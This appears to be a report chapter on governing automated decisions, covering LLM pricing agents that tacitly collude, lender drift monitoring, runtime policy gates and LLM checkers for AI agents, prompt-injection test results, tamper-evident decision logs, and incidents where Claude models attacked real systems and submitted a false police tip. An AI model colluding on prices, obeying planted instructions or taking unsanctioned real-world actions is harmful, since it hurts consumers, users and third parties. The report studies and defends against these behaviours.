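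Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad reported increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station areas where both used the software. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too. Reduced competition would produce this pattern, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and the study does not show that any companies agreed to raise prices.

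If the margin on fuel were 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in the margin would add 2.2 cents, or 1.5% of a price of €1.50, which a driver might not notice. The limits that would have stopped a textbook from being priced at $23 million would not stop such a small increase.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs would also keep prices high. Two agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next round. The agents had no other way to communicate, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. In the study's basic version, firm 1 sells

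q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units at price p₁ when its competitor charges p₂, and each unit costs $1 to supply. The table shows what this formula implies.

| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92, as one owner of both firms would | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 cuts to $1.60 and firm 2 stays at $1.92 | $41 | $17 |

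At $1.92, either firm could gain $7 in the next round by cutting its price. If the other firm responded and both fell back to $1.47, each would lose $12 in every later round. The high price lasts only if the firms expect such a response.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The first led to clearly higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to what a single owner would earn. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds.

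To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports another experiment, in which agents that chose quantities of several products divided the market between them. These simulations have few sellers and simple demand, so they show that LLMs can behave this way but don't measure how often they do in real markets.

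A check inside one firm cannot reliably detect this price coordination. Every price is above cost, below any reasonable ceiling and close to the competitor's, which is too high for the same reason. The firm does not know its competitor's costs or software, or what the price would have been under competition. It does see its profit rising, but that looks like a sign that the software works. The firm also cannot safely ask its competitor for the missing information. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice against publicly disclosing anything about pricing algorithms, since regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

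A firm can still test its software before using it by running it against a copy of itself in a simulated market, checking whether the price settles above the competitive level, and comparing different instructions. This would not show what happens against a competitor's unknown program. Finding that out requires data from several firms. German authorities collect prices from every petrol station in the country, which allowed researchers to compare stations with and without competitors.

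### Drift and late outcomes

A model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. To find it, an organisation compares a recent period with an earlier one. For the lender, the main comparisons are these:

| What the lender compares | What a difference may mean | When the figures arrive |
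|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data now and in the training data | Different people are applying, or a supplier has changed a field | The same day |
| Scores and refusal rates now and earlier | The data, the model or the minimum score has changed | The same day |
| Early missed payments on new and older loans | The model may be overestimating repayment | After a few months |
| Predicted and actual defaults | The model's estimates are wrong | After about two years |

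Lenders often summarise the first two comparisons with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands and add up

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

over all the bands, where e is the earlier share of applicants in a band and a is the recent share. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. Suppose the share of applicants in the lowest of three score bands rises from 20% to 30%, while the share in the highest falls from 30% to 20%. The index is only 0.08, although half as many again are now in the lowest band. The rule also ignores sample size. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed.

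The length of the recent period, or window, determines what the comparison can detect. Suppose the lender normally refuses 40% of its 10,000 daily applications, and a fault raises this to 44% for one day. That rise is about eight times the typical daily variation due to chance. In a 30-day average, the same fault raises the refusal rate to only 40.13%, which is easily mistaken for chance. A one-hour window would reveal the fault sooner but would raise more false alarms, because the rate varies more from hour to hour.

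If a lender's refusal rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, no week looks unusual beside the one before, but the rate rises by about five points in a year. The lender would find this only by comparing each week with a fixed period in the past. Applications in December may differ from those in June every year, so it helps to compare with the same month a year earlier.

The first two comparisons show that something has changed, but not whether the decisions have become worse. More people with low incomes may apply, and the model may still score them correctly. Applicants may also look the same as before but repay less often, which the lender can learn only from loan outcomes. If repayment behaviour changed in January 2027, the lender would not have complete 24-month results for that month's loans until January 2029. By then, at 10,000 applications a day and 250 working days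 a year, it would have decided about 5 million more applications.

To shorten the wait, the lender can compare new loans with older ones at the same age, for instance by the share with a missed payment in the first three months. If that share rises from 2% to 3% among the 1,000 new loans made in a month, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But people who miss a payment early may differ from those who default in the second year, so the early figure can't replace the later default rate.

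The lender cannot learn whether refused applicants would have repaid by waiting, because they have no loan to repay. To check whether its 87% minimum is still right, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below that minimum. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, a loan to someone with an 84% chance of repaying earns $40 on average, compared with $200 from the best other use of the money. A sample of 100 such loans would therefore cost the lender about $16,000 in forgone profit, and about 16 of the borrowers would default.

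## Checks on AI agents that choose their own actions

When an AI agent handles a case from start to finish, harm can also build up over several steps. Suppose an employer's agent processes job applications. One applicant asks for a later interview and attaches a doctor's note. The agent reads the note, books a new time and later ranks all the applicants for the recruiter. It has permission to read the note and to rank applicants, but the ranking may now reflect the applicant's illness, which the employer's policy forbids.

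Engineers can list an ordinary program's actions by reading its code, but an agent's language model chooses each action based on the information it has received so far. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports that an agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task, and that tasks have taken from a few steps to thousands. The employer can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so its gate has to check each action as the agent proposes it. Some checks also require a record of what the agent has already done.

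### Rules for a single action

Fixed rules need requests in a fixed format. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) give each request five fields. A request to email an applicant might list "send email" as the operation, the applicant's file as the resource affected, the address and text as the parameters, "external message" as the risk category, and the stage of the application as the context. The system then checks the request against three sets of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, its owner's rules of conduct, and the rules of the site where it acts. The strictest result applies, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission. The paper is a specification and reports no results, and two of its three authors work for eBay.

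*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks an action while some condition holds, such as an applicant having withdrawn. A "precondition" rule blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a recruiter having approved it. When a fact is missing, the forbidden rule allows an email to the applicant if the file does not show whether they have withdrawn, while the precondition rule blocks the email if the file does not show an approval. The gate that applies these rules takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

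Most policies are written as ordinary text, so someone has to turn them into rules. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners had an LLM do this for an airline's policy and a retailer's. Of the 79 rules it proposed for the airline, 29 had structural defects. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Simple software found such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. In a separate run without that software, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

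A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the LLM turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers replayed old conversations that had ended well and found that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

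### Rules for the whole path

None of these rules would stop the ranking, because the request doesn't mention the doctor's note. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out more generally that most policy software decides each request with no memory of earlier ones.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that does have such a memory. Each policy j is a function

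πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity and registered purpose. Pᵢ is its path so far, a list of i steps, each with a type, an input and an output. The proposed next action is s\*, and Σ holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that taking s\* would violate the policy. For the recruiting agent, it would return 1 if s\* publishes a ranking and Pᵢ contains a health record, and 0 otherwise.

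Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of s\*. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one, so it is not a policy in this sense. The gate can avoid rereading the whole path at every step by keeping a running summary of facts such as whether the agent has opened a health record and whether a person has approved the case.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

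v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If twenty policies each return 0.05, v is about 0.64, so the gate might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the violations as independent. If all twenty policies respond to the same fact, the true probability could still be 5%. The paper has no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a vendor whose product it describes. That product's scores indicate severity and nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates, which is a good reason to prefer rules that return only 0 or 1.

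Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write path rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Their main example blocks an email to an outsider if both a sensitive file and an untrusted document may have influenced it. The same approach gives three rules for the recruiting agent, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
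HealthInfluenced(e) :- HealthRecord(e).
HealthInfluenced(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HealthInfluenced(d).
Deny(a) :- PublishRanking(a), HealthInfluenced(a).
```

The first rule marks the doctor's note. The second marks anything that depends, directly or indirectly, on a marked item. The third blocks any marked ranking.

"Depends on" here means only that one event may have influenced another. The gate cannot detect whether the note changed the ranking, so the agent could not rank anyone for the rest of the session after opening one note. The employer could have one agent arrange interviews and another rank applicants. But a message from the first to the second would also carry the mark, unless the employer made an exception for messages that contain only a date and time. Kaptein and colleagues consider the question of what should pass between agents unsolved.

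*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that ends the agent's whole session when it detects a forbidden combination, and demonstrates it on three illustrative scenarios. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) include statistical tests in their design for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour and for patterns such as repeated small transfers. They have written the software but have not yet tested it empirically.

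### Actions nobody has defined

An agent may also propose an action that no rule covers, such as texting an applicant when the employer has rules only for email. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a gate that refuses every action type the organisation has not defined. The gate records the names of the refused action and its parameters, but not the parameters' values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. Staff then decide whether to define the action and under what rules.

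The gate keeps one entry per action type because a refused agent may try again many times. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security settings and found that 675 of 2,051 runs were blocked at least once. Runs with a block on network access averaged 10.5 refusals. An employer could therefore pause an agent for human review after, say, three refusals of the same action.

Because the gate refuses any action that hasn't been defined, agents can't take a new kind of action until someone defines it. If the gate goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Oswal and Cadeddu accept both drawbacks. They advise against such a gate where an agent has a small, fixed set of actions and no outsider will need proof of what it did. Checks inside the agent's own program are simpler in that case, though one faulty update could disable both the agent and its checks. Oswal and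 Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which makes the gate and has tried it only in private pilots. They report no measured outcomes.

### One ranking request at the gate

Oswal and Cadeddu trace an email through their gate. With the path rule added, the recruiting agent's request would go through similar steps:

1. The agent asks to publish a ranking of 40 applicants on the recruiter's screen. The request states the operation, the job, the ranked list, the risk category and the stage of the hiring process.
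2. The gate identifies the agent from the digital credential that secures the connection, not from a name in the request. It also checks that nobody has switched the agent off.
3. It finds "publish ranking" among the defined actions. If the action were missing, the gate would refuse it here.
4. The single-action rules pass. The job is open, and this agent may rank applicants for it.
5. The path rule fails, because the agent opened a doctor's note earlier in the session.
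6. The gate records the refusal and returns an error. As in Yu and colleagues' design, the error names the rule and the policy sentence behind it, so the agent can change its plan. The employer's software could start a new session that receives only the applications.

The gate can do this only if the agent has to wait for its answer. Some outside services run the agent and send the customer a record afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) labels these arrangements "observe only" so that nobody mistakes a record for a control. The paper's test replayed 96 scripted cases expanded from 24 originals, and Wang works for Ond Holdings, whose product the paper describes.

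### A second language model as the checker

Some policies are hard to reduce to fixed rules. For example, an employer may forbid questions about family plans. A rule that searches emails for the word "children" would miss a question about whether an applicant's "situation at home" allows travel, but a language model might recognise it.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical checker of this kind. A second model receives the user's request, the proposed action, the policy text, the visible state of the records and a description of the tool. It returns one of five levels, from "pass" to "block". In the main test, only "block" stopped the action. The organisation can change the policy by editing the text, without writing code.

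### How well fixed rules worked

Yu and colleagues report the most detailed results. They tested an agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with written policies. The benchmark's tools carry out some changes even when the policy forbids them. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. The researchers used a separate set of handwritten rules to judge whether the agent's changes broke the policy.

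| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant. On the airline tasks, however, the agent became significantly more likely to succeed every time when it attempted a task two, three or four times. Many of the violations without a gate occurred when the agent made a second change after the customer had confirmed only once. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without a gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, so the gate's benefit is smaller but still large.

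The airline gate also stopped much of the agent's activity. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of tasks completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. So at least 89 of its 117 successful runs involved no change and succeeded because the right outcome was to leave the booking alone. A business whose cases mostly require action might see a smaller gain, or a loss.

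Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four handwritten checks on the same airline tasks. GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new runs per condition gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test they did not repeat. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's improvement came from a check on whether a booking could be cancelled, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so an organisation has to measure each check's accuracy separately. The checks added little on retail tasks, where the tools already blocked many forbidden changes. If a check crashed, it let the action go ahead.

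There is less evidence for path rules. Yu and colleagues cite a test of Palumbo and colleagues' system on six selected airline and retail tasks, in which successful runs rose from 52 to 88 out of 90. Results on six selected tasks are weak evidence of how the system would perform on the rest. *Before the Tool Call* reports that an earlier version of the system raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%.

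### What the gate cost legitimate work

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks in which an outsider has planted instructions in something the agent reads, as an applicant might in a résumé. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the outsider wanted. The right-hand columns show results from runs without attacks.

| Tasks | Attacks succeeding, no gate | With gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
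|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule let the agent act only on people, addresses and files that the user had named. Chat tasks often require the agent to act on a person or link it finds in a message, and the rule blocked that too. A recruiting agent that takes applicants' email addresses from their résumés would have the same problem. Despite the zeros, the planted instructions led the agent to make a payment in 8 of 288 banking runs, each time to someone the user had paid before.

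Simpler defences were less effective. Repeating the user's request to the model left 31.9% of banking attacks successful, without reducing how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. Removing tools that a task did not seem to need left 11.8% successful, but the agent then completed only 58.3% of legitimate tasks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, and they revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected legitimate tasks. The banking figures may therefore overstate how well the gate works.

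Two other tests found similar drawbacks. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the computer's operating system. On 361 workplace tasks designed to cause harm, an agent without ActPlane acted unsafely in 106. The system stopped 78 of those, but it intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had handled safely without it. In a 12-task pilot, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) let through between 12.5% and 25% of unsafe requests, depending on the model. None of the pilot's four legitimate tasks was finished, though three produced drafts. In a larger test of the same system, the slowest 5% of responses with one model took about 50 seconds or more.

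Tasks designed to provoke violations are also weak evidence of how often agents commit them in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reported a small, inconclusive test in which coding agents with no gate and only a neutral instruction file did something forbidden in 4 of 60 runs. Where violations are that rare, the harm from blocking legitimate work may outweigh the harm a gate prevents.

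### How well model checkers worked

Shang and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud business, tested checkers on 535 legitimate cases and 535 in which the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, proposed a forbidden action. The first two rows show the agent without a checker. In the other rows, the agent had not seen the policy, and a second model judged the actions it proposed.

| Check | Forbidden cases let through | Legitimate cases blocked |
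|---|---|---|
| None, agent not given the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| None, agent given the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Giving the agent the policy prevented most violations, and several separate checkers did no better. The best checker, trained on similar cases, still missed one violation in twelve. Half the test cases were forbidden, which would be unusual in practice. If only 1% were, about 11% of this checker's blocks would be correct, for the same reason that most flags on loan decisions were false alarms.

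Shang and colleagues kept only cases that a coded rule could definitively decide. The test therefore leaves out vaguely worded policies, such as the one on family plans, where a model should have its greatest advantage over fixed rules.

Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with a model checker that read the whole conversation on the airline tasks. Task completion was about the same, at 47.6% with the fixed rules and 47.2% with the model checker. The model checker made 347 extra model calls over 250 runs and lengthened the average run from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the fixed rules took about three millionths of a second per check. When a smaller local model did the checking, the share of tasks completed on all five attempts fell to 16%, half the figure for fixed rules.

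### Reproducibility, coverage and shared errors

An investigator can rerun a fixed rule on the recorded facts months later and get the same answer. Kaptein and colleagues consider this repeatability essential for any policy that an auditor must verify. A language model may answer differently on a second run, even at its most predictable setting, so Yu and colleagues ran theirs five times on each policy and kept only the rules that most runs produced. A hosted model may also change when its supplier updates it.

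Fixed rules cover only what somebody has written down. Of the 40 retail violations that passed Yu and colleagues' gate, 21 broke two policy clauses for which the LLM had produced no rule. An AI model used as a checker can read every clause but may get the facts wrong. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 160 changes, it disagreed with their handwritten rules on 77. They settled 33 of these disagreements from the records or the policy's wording. The model was wrong about the facts in 30, and the rules had missed a violation in three. In one case, the model judged a booking made 23 hours earlier to be too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, mostly whether one confirmation could cover several changes, and the last stayed unresolved.

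A checker can also share the errors of the system it checks. If an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and a checker independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all cases are wrong and get through. If the checker misreads the same cases as the agent, that share can rise to 10%. Two models may share errors because they come from the same developer, learned from similar text, or read the same faulty record. A checker can also inherit errors in training. Shang and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts from another LLM, so any consistent mistake in those verdicts could pass to the checker. The checker therefore needs checking too, a problem Marín and Chaudhary call "governing the governor".

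Fixed rules can share errors as well. The airline's policy barred changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket but allowed a change of cabin. Yu and colleagues' gate blocked both. The handwritten rules they used to judge the gate also prohibited both, so the researchers counted the wrongful refusals as correct. They found the error only when they had a model review a sample of the refusals and compared its objections with the policy. An employer could look for such errors in its recruiting agent's rules by having people who did not write them judge a sample of blocked and allowed actions against the original policy.

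## Decision records: what to keep and how to make them trustworthy

To judge old decisions against a policy, reviewers need a record of what the system did and what information it had at the time. The lender in the earlier examples would use these records to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, work out how a fault happened, find everyone the fault harmed, and prove to a regulator or court what took place.

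### What to store

To explain a decision, the lender needs the factors behind the score and the applicant's figures as the model received them, so that the applicant can spot a wrong one. Investigators of a fault also need the source of each figure, the versions of the model and rules, and the result of every check, including those that passed. To find everyone affected, staff need the same searchable fields in every record, because a note saying "income looked odd" doesn't help them search 10,000 cases. A court will want to know when each step happened, who or what approved it, and whether anyone could have edited the record since.

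Bhadane and colleagues store the value and version of every input their rules used, including facts about the case, thresholds, deadlines and earlier decisions.

Suppose the lender had installed a check that compares supplied income with stated income, but the check broke down on the morning the supplier switched to monthly figures. One refusal might leave this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
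| Decision | 9 March, no. 2,128; applicant 88213 (name stored separately); car loan, $8,000 |
| Times | Refusal proposed 11:07:42; letter sent 11:07:44 |
| Annual income used | $5,000, from the income supplier, file format 13 |
| Annual income stated | $60,000, from the application form |
| Existing debts | $6,200, from the credit bureau |
| Model and result | Repayment model 4.2; 71% chance of repayment |
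| Rule and proposal | Minimum 87%, credit policy 31; refuse |
| Check: required fields present | Pass |
| Check: income within range | Pass |
| Check: applicant at least 18 | Pass |
| Check: unusual applicant | Pass (distance 2.1, limit 4) |
| Check: income sources agree | No result; timed out after 2 seconds |
| Check: stated reason matches score | Pass |
| Gate | Allow; the income comparison fails open |
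| Letter | "Income too low for the amount requested" |
| Human involvement | None |

The two incomes suggest that the problem came from the monthly figures, and the timed-out check explains why the letter went out anyway. If the software had recorded only failures, the timeout would have looked like a pass.

Staff can now search for every decision that used file format 13. They find about 670, including, say, 430 refusals. When they rerun the refusals with the correct incomes, they find that the lender would have refused 270 anyway and owes the other 160 applicants a new decision. Staff should rerun the approvals too, since an incorrectly low income may have raised an applicant's interest rate.

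The software should store the proposal and the check results before it sends the letter. If it wrote the record only afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a letter with no record. After sending the letter, it should add the outcome as a second entry. An override on 12 March would be a third entry, and the original would stay unchanged.

### Getting the same result again

Replay means running a past decision again from its record. To replay its own scoring model, the lender has to keep four kinds of material:

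- the input values exactly as the model received them, since a link to the customer's file would lead to whatever the file contains today
- the model itself and the code that prepared the inputs, with the versions of any software they rely on
- the rules and thresholds in force
- anything the program looked up or generated as it ran, such as a random number, a reply from another company or the date

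The date is easy to forget. An applicant who was 17 in March could pass the age check in a replay run in December.

Bhadane and colleagues replay a case using the model's recorded output instead of calling the model again. Such a replay would confirm that 71% is below 87% and that the policy therefore required a refusal. The lender has to rerun the model to check that it gives this applicant 71%.

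It may be unable to do that with a language model that another company hosts, because the supplier may have changed or retired the version. Another obstacle is the variation between runs mentioned earlier, which arises partly because the supplier's computers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can affect the order in which they add numbers. Because of rounding, the totals then differ very slightly. This occasionally changes a word, which can change the words that follow. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same prompt 1,000 times at its most predictable setting and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that grouping made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

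A lender that uses a hosted model should therefore store the full request, the settings, the version the supplier reports and the complete answer. It could also rerun the request 100 times. If the model refused the applicant in only 60 of those runs, the original refusal was partly due to chance. That conclusion holds only if the supplier hasn't changed the model since the original decision.

### Recorded facts and a model's account of its reasons

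A language model that refuses a loan application can also write an explanation. The lender should keep the explanation but label it as the model's statement, separate from the inputs and check results. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match what led to the refusal.

Rastogi found factual errors in such accounts, as described earlier, but omissions are harder to spot. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but a lender that stored only the explanation might still have no record of what changed the answer.

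A stored transcript allows a better test, because investigators can change one detail and run the model again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. To test whether the models attacked only because they believed the instructions, the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still attacked.

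An employer could use the same method on the recruiting agent that read a doctor's note. It would rerun the ranking many times with and without the note in the transcript, then compare where the applicant finishes. That would be better evidence than the agent's statement that the note made no difference.

### Making changes detectable

In an ordinary database, an administrator can often change an old entry without leaving an obvious trace. A lender facing a lawsuit would have a motive to do so. Engineers can make such changes detectable in four steps:

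1. Append-only storage lets programs add entries but not edit or delete them. This stops accidents and most staff, though perhaps not someone who controls the machine.
2. A hash function turns each entry into a digest, a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is always 256 bits long. Changing one digit of an income produces a completely different digest, and no publicly known method can find two entries with the same one.
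3. Each entry also includes the digest of the entry before it, which makes the log a hash chain. If eₙ is the content of the nth entry and H is the hash function, its digest is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ). An edit to entry 2,128 changes its digest, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 2,129. To hide the edit, someone would have to recalculate all 7,872 later digests of that day.
4. Software can do that in a fraction of a second, so the lender sends the latest digest to an outside party, such as an auditor, every hour. The auditor sees no applicant's data. Anyone who later recalculates the chain can compare the result with the auditor's copy, and the lender can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last hand-over, about 1,000 at most.

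With a chain, the lender might have to disclose hundreds of other people's entries in court to connect one applicant's entry to the auditor's digest. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software calculates a digest for each entry, hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single digest, the root, is left. The auditor keeps the root. To show that an entry belongs to the tree, the lender discloses the entry and one neighbouring digest from each level. That is at most 14 digests for a day's 10,000 entries, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and at most 22 for a year's 2.5 million. Web browsers already depend on this technique. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees since 2013.

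Kaul and colleagues add digital signatures. Their agent signs a record of the action, the policies that applied, each judgement and the outcome. The gate's software then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature, so any later change is detectable. The record contains the policy's digest as well as its version number, so an edit to version 3 would show even if nobody changed the version number. An outside investigator can fetch the policy with that digest, replay the decision and compare the results. The scheme depends on keeping the signing keys secret, since a thief with both could sign a false record.

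### False and missing entries

Matching digests prove only that nobody has changed the entries since the lender handed the digest over. If the supplier sent the wrong income, the log keeps the wrong figure and the digests still match. Bhadane and colleagues' design can establish that the required facts are present, where they came from and whether they agree with one another, but it leaves a person to judge whether the decision was right.

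A log also cannot reveal a decision that nobody recorded. Numbering the entries only exposes the removal of an entry from the middle. The comparison with the mail server described earlier would find some of the missing decisions. A dishonest lender could also keep two logs and give the auditor the root of one and the regulator the root of the other, so the auditor and regulator have to compare the roots they received.

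The outside party's timestamp proves that an entry existed by noon, but not that somebody wrote it at 11:07. A loan officer who invented a justification at 11:50 could still get it into the noon digest.

### Whether records reduce harm

The benefit of records depends on what people do with them after a bad decision. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which show what records make possible but not how often organisations use them.

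In 2018 the American bank Wells Fargo disclosed a fault, dating from 2010, in a program that helped decide whether borrowers in difficulty qualified for easier mortgage terms. The program had overstated lawyers' fees, which made some borrowers appear not to qualify. The bank initially found 625 affected customers and set aside $8 million for them. By November it had found that it had wrongly denied new terms, or failed to offer them, to about 870 customers, and about 545 of them had lost their homes. It could identify these customers years later only because it still had data on their cases, but by then it was too late to save most of the homes.

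Missing records caused much of the harm in Britain's Windrush scandal. Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain before 1973 had a legal right to stay, but the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, had given many of them no document and kept no list of who they were. In 2010 it also destroyed a set of cards recording people's arrival, which would not have proved continuous residence but could have supported a claim. As employers, landlords and hospitals came under pressure to check immigration status, people who could not prove theirs lost jobs, homes and medical care. Many could not get the decisions corrected until 2018, when the government set up a team to help them find evidence. People made most of these decisions, but an applicant wrongly refused by software would be in the same position if neither side had kept the data.

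### A false tip that nobody read

Even a complete record is useless until someone reads it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including the Philadelphia police's site for tips about unsolved murders. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as an invented witness who could "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

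Anthropic now had a record of the tip in its test transcript, and the police had one in their tip records. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The company stopped the test that day but did not tell the police until 7 October, explaining that it had first completed a technical review. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then. They found it marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. They called the delay unacceptable.

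Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, and the tip falls under one of them, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The report describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because of the spam filter and the police's own review procedures. According to Novaknown, Anthropic also said the model appeared to be producing example content. That may well explain what happened, but the police received a first-person statement about a real murder, and only the record of what the model sent shows that.

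The delay was understandable because Anthropic had been reviewing old transcripts since July, starting with security tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August. If someone had read the July transcript within a few days, Anthropic might have restricted form submissions before the August applications.

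In the security investigation, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained an incident from January. Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It was not realistic for people to read those, since at five minutes each they would have needed about 770,000 hours. The wider search found no further incident as serious as the first four.

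A narrower daily search would suit cases like the false tip. Software could list every form a model had submitted to a real website, and a person could read the list each morning, with no need to judge in advance which tests were risky. The list would need a named reader and a deadline, or it could be ignored like the 97 emails Knight Capital's staff received about their faulty router before the market opened.

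### Storage, privacy and records used against people

Records of ordinary loan decisions are cheap to store. At 20 kilobytes each, 2.5 million records a year take up 50 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. An agent's full transcript is larger and more intrusive because it includes everything the agent read. The recruiting agent's transcript would contain the doctor's note, and copying it into a permanent log would spread the applicant's health data further than the original mistake did.

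Records can also harm the people in them. A lender might use an old refusal as a reason for a new one, or sell lists of people who were short of money. A thief could use the income and debt figures for fraud. Loan officers appear in the records too. If managers punished every override that turned out badly, officers would learn not to override even wrong refusals.

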